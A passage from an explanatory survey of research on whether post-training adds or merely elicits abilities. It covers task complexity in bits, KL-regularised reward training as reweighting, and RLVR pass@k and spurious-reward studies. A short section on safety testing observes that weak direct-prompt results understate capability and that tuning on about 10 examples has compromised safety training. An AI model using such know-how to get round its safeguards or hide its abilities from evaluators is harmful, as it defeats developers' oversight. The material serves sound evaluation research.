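Examples, prompts and parameters are different units, so it is hard to tell whether these results support one claim or several. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) converts them all into bits, based on how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task.

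A task $T$ consists of a range of inputs $x$, with a probability for each, and a rule $S$ for scoring answers. For GSM8K, $x$ is a problem, and $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S(x, P(x))\big]$$

The *task complexity* at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

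$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Such a program must contain everything it needs. To solve 90% of school mathematics problems it would have to process English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose the program can also read the weights $\theta$ of a language model, and that the weights do not count towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

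$P_\theta$ is the program with access to those weights. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have a large $C(T_\delta)$ but a small $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ once $\theta$ is a pretrained model. The definition of $C$ extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Neither quantity is computable, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound.

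Vergara-Browne and colleagues write each program as a Python script and add up the bits in the script and in any data or parameters stored with it. Existing software libraries are free, and each ordinary trained parameter costs 16 bits. For prompts and training examples, the program uses the language model itself as a compressor, through a technique called arithmetic coding. A text $x$ then takes up about

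$$-\log_2 P_\theta(x)$$

bits, which is the pretraining loss for that text in different units. Text that the model predicts well is therefore cheap to store.

The work of finding a program does not add to its length. A team may train on hundreds of thousands of examples to find a few good parameters, but only those parameters and the script are counted.

### What short programs achieve

The experiments used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The team mostly started from the weights at the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training had added synthetic solutions and thinking traces. Without any help, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. Short programs raised the scores a great deal:

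| Model | Task | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | School mathematics | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) |
| Olmo 3 32B | School mathematics | 78.4% | about 1.2 × 10⁶ bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | School mathematics | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) |
| SmolLM3 3B | School mathematics | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B | English to French | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) |

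BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 without help.

Very little of the 4,358-bit program can be about mathematics. A script that only runs a model on the test questions takes 2,952 bits. One that adds a prompt takes 3,704, and one that trains on stored examples takes 2,832. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or fewer than 200 bytes, for a compressed prompt or examples, which is too little to teach a model English and arithmetic.

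Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training on stored examples scored best in the middle of the range, and trained parameters scored best among the longest. Pretraining was essential throughout. Starting from random weights, Olmo 3 7B reached at most 1.1% on the GSM8K math test, so the mathematics training data could not have produced the ability by itself. Random weights scored 26.6% on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, probably because even gibberish can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas.

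The six-gigabyte figure for SmolLM3 is probably far too high, so it may not be the counterexample it appears to be. A program that long could hold a complete replacement model, since three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits. The whole mathematics training set compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training could be more than a thousand times shorter, if it reached the same score.

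Once SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B had been post-trained, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) added little to their scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it reachable with a short program. But both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect, so the team also ran the comparison on two other tasks. Mid-training took place between the two sets of weights, so the difference should not be attributed to post-training alone.

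Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Easier access doesn't fully explain these gains. Either the later training added ability, or the team missed a better program for the pretrained model. Upper bounds can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

### Tasks on which more examples keep helping

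Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the prediction that a small set of examples is enough. They tuned Llama 3, Llama 2 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of one task at a time. Scores on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept rising, and a power law described the rise well:

$$\text{score} \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. When the team sorted the mistakes by type, they found that formatting errors levelled off after only 100 examples, while errors of reasoning continued to fall.

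They also repeated LIMA's experiment using a test with right answers. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems after tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after tuning on 1,000 GSM8K examples. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's replies 84.4% of the time and almost never preferred the GSM8K-tuned model's. A high win rate in LIMA's original study is therefore poor evidence that 1,000 examples were enough for mathematics.

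In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff and wrote two questions about each. One was about the fact itself, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. After training on the events, the base model correctly answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the two-step ones. A version first trained to answer multi-step questions, using data with no news in it, and then on the events scored 81% and 55%.

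Post-training can therefore add facts. But Zhou and colleagues wrote that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" in pretraining, and a hundred news items hardly contradict that. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, also describes learning new knowledge from small, specialised collections after pretraining as highly data-inefficient. Part of the multi-step version's advantage came from easier access to information. When the team put the event, and so the answer, into the prompt, the base model still missed 51% of the direct questions, while the tuned version missed 14%.

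In reply to the objection based on the power law, Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that a small program may reach a high score without reaching the highest possible one. Their definition includes the target score $\delta$ for this reason. Olmo 3 32B got to 72.2% with 545 bytes, and 151 kilobytes added only about six points. This fairly answers the claim that a rising curve refutes the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because they do not fix how short the program must be or how high the score must be. The original prediction, that a rather small set of examples is enough, does badly on mathematics.

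### Changing only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, drew the line between superficial and deep inside the model. A language model's last layer turns its internal summary of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything else in the base model and trained only a change $\Delta W$ to that layer:

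$$\text{token scores} = (W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

Here $f_b(x)$ is the base model's internal summary of the text $x$, and $W_b$ is its original last layer. The training target was the output of the tuned model, so that nothing new came in from other data. Whatever the changed layer could reproduce counted as superficial. For Llama 2 13B, the results were:

| Version | GSM8K | Truthful and informative answers | Harm score (lower is better) |
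|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% | 23% | 4.34 |
| With the URIAL prompt | 17.7% | 50% | 1.23 |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 51% | 4.61 |
| New last layer | 22.6% | 55% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 32.4% | 71% | 1.00 |

The new layer matched Llama 2 Chat on safety but recovered only 62% of its gain in mathematics. One problem was to total a bakery order: 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new layer, it correctly calculated the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues take this error as a sign that arithmetic needs more than a change of style. One wrong digit is weak evidence, but the ten-point gap across the whole test supports their interpretation.

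Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the definition because they see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a change to the last layer can reach it. When they tried the method on Olmo 3 7B, it produced longer programs and lower scores than other methods. The last layer holds a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so a new last layer takes many bits to write down, whereas a short prompt affects the computation in every layer.

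*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) also suggests that post-training changes more than the last layer. It compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judgements such as whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training changed how the models used information about the text more than it changed the information itself, which broadly fits the hypothesis. But in the two models with intermediate versions available, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers.

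### Whether "superficial" is the right word

Lambert accepts much of the evidence, though he is usually counted among the critics. His Interconnects post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour that the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps the same chassis and engine but gains a lot of speed by improving the aerodynamics. His example is OLMoE, an open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training, while most of the pretraining stayed the same.

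He objects to the word "superficial" and to the lesson that people drew from LIMA. He argues that a thousand examples can change a model's style and its scores on chat tests, but that these changes often do not carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems teaches a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on many other reasoning tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to both him and Raghavendra and colleagues by pointing to the target score. That addresses how quickly scores level off, but not his objection to the word "superficial".

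In the bakery problem, the new last layer mostly changed the layout of the answer, putting each item on its own line. The model then multiplied, where before it had only added prices. When a model writes its reasoning one token at a time, the format of its answer is part of how it solves the problem. The first few tokens of a reply can affect what follows in a similar way.

Small changes to the tuning data can also do harm. In a separate training study, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about who wrote a news text to otherwise identical tuning data. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper and textbook passages. But on chat messages its judgements reversed, and it tended to rate human messages as more likely to come from an AI.

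"Superficial" therefore describes how little information post-training has to add for many tasks, but it understates the effects. Most people who use an assistant don't have a carefully designed prompt, let alone a set of training examples. If a model solves fewer than 30% of school mathematics problems when asked plainly and 72% with 545 more bytes, those bytes make it much more useful. Post-training supplies this help in advance, for many tasks at once. Program length doesn't measure that usefulness, or the work of finding the right bytes.

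### What a weak test result leaves open

The same gap matters for safety testing. A developer may test whether a model could help with something dangerous by asking it directly, and find that it does badly. Olmo 3 32B would have looked poor at school mathematics in such a test. A weak result under ordinary prompts is little evidence of what either a base model or a finished assistant could do after a small adaptation. Nor does a refusal show that a model lacks the ability. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which further tuning on as few as 10 examples compromised a model's safety training.

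Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that developers use their measure when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If $I(T_\delta; \theta)$ is low for a harmful task, access to the weights does not make the task much easier. Nobody can yet calculate this directly, because it requires the length of the shortest program that performs the task without any model. Upper bounds on $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ are also one-sided evidence, since a failed search for a short program, like a failed prompt, may only mean that the testers missed a better one.

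Testers can still reduce the uncertainty by trying what an outsider could try, including good prompts, worked examples and some further training, and by reporting how much effort each score took. The right amount of effort depends on who will have access, since someone who holds the weights has more options than someone who can only send messages to the model. Program length only partly reflects that effort, because finding 13 useful numbers takes a full course of reinforcement learning. But the numbers take up only 26 bytes, so once someone has found them, they are easy to share with anyone who has the same weights and the code to apply them.

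## Reward as a reweighting of the base model

Reinforcement learning found those 13 numbers by raising the probability of replies that earned a reward. The KL-penalised objective used in RLHF has an exact solution, in which the tuned model is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Claims that reward training cannot give a model new abilities often rest on this result.

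The mathematics is the same for any reference model, but the argument is easiest to follow with the base model as the reference instead of the usual instruction-tuned model.

### Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt $x$, and suppose that training can set the probability of every possible reply $y$ separately, as long as the probabilities add up to one. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which training multiplies a reply's probability, so that $\pi(y \mid x) = w(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The objective for that prompt is

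$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log w(y) \,\big]$$

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for finding a maximum under a constraint. Add the term $\lambda\big(1 - \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\big)$, which is zero whenever the probabilities add up to one. Then take the derivative with respect to the probability of a single reply and set it to zero:

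$$r(x,y) - \beta \log w(y) - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the logarithm gives

$$\log w(y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

The last term is the same for every reply. After taking exponentials it becomes a constant factor, and its value must be whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

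There is only one such optimum, because the objective is strictly concave, like a hill with a single peak. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since it is a sum over all possible replies, but it cancels when one reply is compared with another:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_a \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)}{\beta}\right)$$

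The new odds of one reply against another are the old odds times a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. Two replies with the same reward keep the odds they had before.

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists also derived it, and researchers tuning language models later largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, in which a prior belief times the weight of new evidence gives an updated belief. The base model is the prior, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the weight of the evidence.

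### A worked example

Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a correct solution earns a reward of 1 while anything else earns 0. The odds of a correct solution start at 1 to 99. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies them by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the chance of a correct solution rises to 99.6%. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is only 2.7, and the chance rises to 2.7%.

If the base probability is one in a billion, the same factor of 22,000 raises it to only about 0.002%. A million samples from the base model would have a 0.1% chance of containing even one correct solution.

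| Base probability of a correct solution | After training, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | under 0.000001% | 0.002% | 98.6% |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a formula that helps to explain these jumps. If correct solutions have base probability $p$, moving all the probability onto them produces a KL divergence of $-\log p$ from the base model. That is 4.6 if $p$ is one in a hundred and 20.7 if it is one in a billion. Multiplied by $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.46 and 2.07. Training can gain a reward of at most 1, so the move is worthwhile in the first case but not the second. With $\beta = 0.04$ the larger penalty falls to 0.83, and the move is worthwhile in both cases.

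A coefficient of 0.04 is not unusually small. *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats it as a strong penalty, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training on school mathematics with 0.001. Such recipes also rescale the rewards, so their coefficients do not fit the formula exactly. Still, penalties of this size would often let a one-in-a-billion solution become the usual one. Finding such a solution is harder, because the optimum covers every possible reply, including those that no training run will sample.

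### What counts as within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation and creation by what a model can produce in practice. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. For individual behaviours, elicitation means making one already in the set more reliable, and creation means adding a new one to it.

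They describe four regimes:

- **Common behaviour** already appears in ordinary use, such as a familiar layout or tone. Examples and rewards both make it steadier.
- **Rare but reachable behaviour** appears under repeated sampling, like the 1% solution above. A reward can make it common very quickly, and Li and Liu warn that the resulting jump in test scores is easy to mistake for creation.
- **Behaviour behind a barrier** depends on a series of unlikely steps, as in a long proof or a task that needs several tools. Getting there takes a different way of producing attempts, such as search or rewards for useful intermediate steps.
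- **Unsupported behaviour** has no probability under the base model, so training needs new information from outside.

Whether a behaviour is rare or behind a barrier depends on how you search for it. Suppose a solution takes nine steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A complete solution then has probability $0.1^9$, so finding one by sampling whole solutions would take about a billion tries on average. If a checker approved each step before the model went on, the model would need about ten tries per step, or ninety in all.

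Strictly unsupported behaviour hardly exists in a language model. A reply with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a model's output layer gives every token some probability, however small, unless the software blocks it. They therefore count a question as accessible only if the chance of a correct reply exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

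$$A_\epsilon(m) = \{\, x : \Pr(\text{a reply from } m \text{ to } x \text{ is correct}) > \epsilon \,\}$$

With such a threshold, reweighting isn't always elicitation. In the table, a penalty of 0.04 raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to 98.6%. Training has only reweighted the base model's outputs, but it has brought the solution within practical reach, which counts as creation under Li and Liu's definition. The formula alone therefore can't show that reward training only elicits existing abilities.

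### Examples from a stronger teacher

Supervised training also fits the formula. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of the example replies. As Fan shows, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the examples, a measure of their variety that does not depend on the model. Training can only reduce the second part, which is zero when the model reproduces the examples' distribution. Li and Liu then work backwards to the reward that would have led to the same result. It is

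$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives $\pi^* = q$. Replies that are more common among the examples than in the base model effectively receive a positive reward.

This works for almost any set of examples, provided the base model gives each of them some probability, so calling a method "reweighting" puts little limit on what it can do. The source of the replies matters more. Fan also shows that sampling replies from the reference model (here, the base model), weighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and training on them as ordinary examples has the same optimum as KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

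A stronger teacher can supply replies that the student would rarely produce itself. If the student gives a teacher's solution a probability of one in a billion, reward training would almost never come across it. Supervised training starts from the written solution, which has a loss of 20.7 nats, and raises its probability directly. Olmo 3's mid-training on reasoning from OpenAI's models is an example of this.

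Wu and colleagues compared supervised training with a reinforcement learning method called DAPO, using the same Qwen base model and dataset. With 256 tries per question, supervised training kept or increased the number of questions solved on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. Comparisons like this can mix the effect of the training method with the effect of extra information, because the dataset's solutions contain information that a reward for correct answers doesn't provide. Li and Liu recommend comparing reward training with supervised training on samples selected by the same checker.

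### The argument for a limit

The claim that reward training cannot take a model beyond its base rests on five premises:

1. A KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to the base model.
2. The model learns only from replies that it samples itself.
3. Learning on one problem does not change the model's chances on another.
4. Separate skills do not join into solutions that the model has never produced.
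5. The reference model stays the same throughout training.

If all five premises hold, a solution that the base model practically never produces will not earn a reward, and even if it did, the penalty would limit how much training could raise its probability. Only the second premise holds up well, and it also has exceptions.

### Weak penalties and the need for samples

Many recipes, including Olmo 3's, have no KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without one because two copies of the model would not fit in the memory of the two processors available. *LORE* (2025), a model that judges search results, was trained without one because its developers thought the penalty restricted exploration too much.

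In tests where a reward came only at the end of a task, *Target Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO, a common algorithm, got worse over training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *PrAg-PO* found that a stronger penalty delayed such a collapse but gave considerably lower accuracy, because the model stayed too close to its starting point.

Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the training objective doesn't depend on the base model at all. Korbak and colleagues note that if one reply scores higher than all others, the optimal model always gives that reply, however rare it was at first. Dymetman points out that if replies are only scored as right or wrong, there are infinitely many optimal models. A model that repeats one memorised correct solution scores as well as a model that produces many different correct solutions.

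The need to sample a good reply remains. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples $T$ that training must draw. Leaving out constant factors, it is

$$T \gtrsim \min\left\{ C,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right) \right\}, \qquad C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

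$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the optimum raises any reply's probability. $C$ is about 100 for the 1% solution with $\beta = 0.1$ and about a billion for the billion-to-one solution with $\beta = 0.04$. The proof covers the hardest cases within a simple family of models, so particular problems may be easier.

Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that explores by choosing carefully which replies to score can learn from few rewards, even when the base model covers good replies poorly. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) contains a similar result for models that improve by judging their own output. Reducing the number of samples is harder, but under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues can do it by exploring one step at a time, much like the checker in the nine-step example.

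### Learning that carries over

The derivation sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose that a small training step of size $\eta$ makes a correct reply $y$ to problem $x$ more probable. Its effect on a reply $y'$ to another problem $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

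Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the logarithm of a probability. The product is positive when parameter changes that help with the first problem also help with the second. The third premise amounts to assuming that this product is always zero.

Even moderate carry-over can matter a lot. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate per step from 10% to 50%, the chance of sampling the nine-step solution would rise from one in a billion to $0.5^9$, or about one in 500. Ordinary sampling during training could then produce the solution, even though the model had never been rewarded on that problem.

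*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that this can happen in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. When the training problems range smoothly from easy to hard, progress on each level prepares the model for the next. When there are large gaps in difficulty, the model stops improving for long periods and then improves suddenly. The proof assumes that hard problems are longer versions of easy ones, but real hard problems may need rarer skills.

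How much carries over depends on the task. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports that training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles strongly helped with easier ones, but that the effect was much weaker for school-style mathematics and programming. These results measure how training on hard problems affects easier ones, while escaping the limit requires gains on easy problems to carry over to hard ones.

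### Combining small skills

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested whether a model that has every skill a task requires can learn from rewards alone to combine them. The experiment used two operations on a string of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Each test problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind, and a program checked every intermediate string.

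Three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, learned the two operations separately and performed each almost perfectly. None solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries. After identical reinforcement learning, two of them still solved none, while Gemma 3 1B answered 48% correctly on the first try. The training logs show that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning, which helps explain the difference. If it solved each of these only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 samples, so it could easily have had no successes in the 9,600 samples on the test problems.

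A few worked combinations had a large effect. After 100 of them, Qwen3 1.7B, one of the models that had failed, solved 6% of the test problems on the first try, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. After 300, it solved 75%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99%. Models that had learned only the first operation stayed at zero after 100 combinations. After 300, they occasionally solved a problem, and reinforcement learning then raised their scores to between 17% and 40%.

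A model can therefore combine skills into solutions that had been extremely rare, which contradicts the fourth premise. In this experiment, however, the model first had to produce a few complete solutions by chance. The models were small and the task artificial, so the number of examples needed is weak evidence about mathematics or programming in general.

### Moving the starting point

Some developers replace the reference model during training with a newer version of the model. The penalty then measures distance from the new starting point. If each round reaches its optimum, with the same rewards and the same $\beta$, the factors multiply, and after $m$ rounds

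$$\pi_m(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{m\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. As *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also shows, this equals a single round against the original reference with $\beta$ divided by $m$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the billion-to-one solution reaches 0.002% after one round, 33% after two and 99.99% after three. Repeated rounds can thus remove the limit set by the penalty. They do not remove the need for samples, because a training run that never comes across the solution has no reason to raise its probability even in the first round.

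### Where real training departs from the formula

With right-or-wrong rewards, exact reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct reply to a problem by the same factor. Wu and colleagues prove that the ranking among correct replies then stays the same and that pass@k cannot fall for any $k$. But in experiments on whether reward training adds reasoning ability, pass@k has often been lower after training when $k$ is large, so in those cases training did something other than exact reweighting.

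Dymetman suggests a reason. As $\beta$ shrinks, the exact optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out, which keeps all the variety of the correct ones. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, although it can easily memorise one correct answer. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences are correct, but the model's choice of last token could depend only on the middle one. After training, the model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token at $\beta = 0.2$, and nearly all of it on one sequence at $\beta = 0.1$. Other settings of the same model would have stayed much closer to the filtered distribution.

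The proofs describe an ideal optimiser working on one prompt at a time, so researchers have to estimate by experiment how probable complete solutions to hard problems are under a real base model, and how much learning carries over between problems. These estimates are uncertain even with many samples. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.037%, with 95% confidence. Reweighting with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise that rate to 89%. A trained model could therefore usually solve a problem that the base model had failed thousands of times, even if training only amplified a solution that the base model could already produce.

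## Does reward training add reasoning ability or reveal it?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLVR, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check, gives models new abilities. The researchers gave base models and their tuned versions hundreds of tries at the same problems. The tuned models were much more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough tries. The paper concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Some later experiments support this conclusion and others contradict it.

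### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models (Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) to versions that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the tuned versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, whose developers rewarded correct answers to GSM8K and MATH problems and did no supervised tuning beforehand. Both models in a pair received the same prompt without worked examples, and each produced up to 1,024 answers per problem.

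The tuned models solved more problems with one try ($k = 1$), but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k = 128$. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the Qwen2.5 7B base model solved 23 at least once. Its tuned version solved 19, all among those 23. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models for those tests had already had instruction tuning.

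The curves can cross like this if training makes success rates more extreme. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. With one try per problem, the average score rises from 15.5% to 47.5%. With 256 tries, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B. Its average is then 96%, while the tuned model reaches only 50%.

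Pass@k can also detect real gains in reasoning ability. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised its pass@k curve well above the base model's at every k.

The evidence that RLVR failed to add solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that it removed them. In a more controlled experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones from the same collection, as well as on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

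| Training steps | One try, training problems | One try, new problems | 256 tries, new problems | 256 tries, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, pass@256 had hardly changed. The team also tried five other algorithms. Of the six, three finished slightly above the base model on the new problems and three slightly below, and all six finished slightly above it on MATH-500. The decline was clearer with longer training. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the 2,000 training problems. By then the model did much better on those problems than on new ones, so repeating a small training set may explain part of the decline.

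Another part of the gap in pass@k comes from the tuned model's less varied answers. When the team raised the tuned model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Random and wrong rewards

If reward training mostly brings out existing ability, a bad reward might work almost as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developer had specialised in mathematics. The model began at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had improved under every reward they tried:

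| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, the team kept only the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. Rewarding answers by coin toss still produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

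In two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, random and wrong rewards did little and sometimes made the models worse, while correct rewards clearly improved OLMo 2. Many papers on reward training had drawn their conclusions mainly from Qwen models, and Shao and colleagues advised researchers to test their methods on other families too.

They traced part of the difference to a habit of writing Python code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in about 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Of those answers, 60.9% were correct, against 28.0% of the rest. Under the spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* attributes much of the effect of RLVR on these models to this change. But if accuracy within each kind of answer stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would add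 only about 8 points, and going to 100% would add 11.5, so the habit probably doesn't explain the whole 21.4 points.

It is surprising that random rewards have any consistent effect. Let $A$ be an answer's reward minus the average for its group. If the reward does not depend on the answer, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

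so the changes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues suggest in a revised version of their paper that a safety limit in the algorithm, called clipping, upsets this balance. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can go all the way to 100% without reaching it. The limit therefore holds back increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, which strengthens habits the model already has.

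### Memorised problems and other explanations

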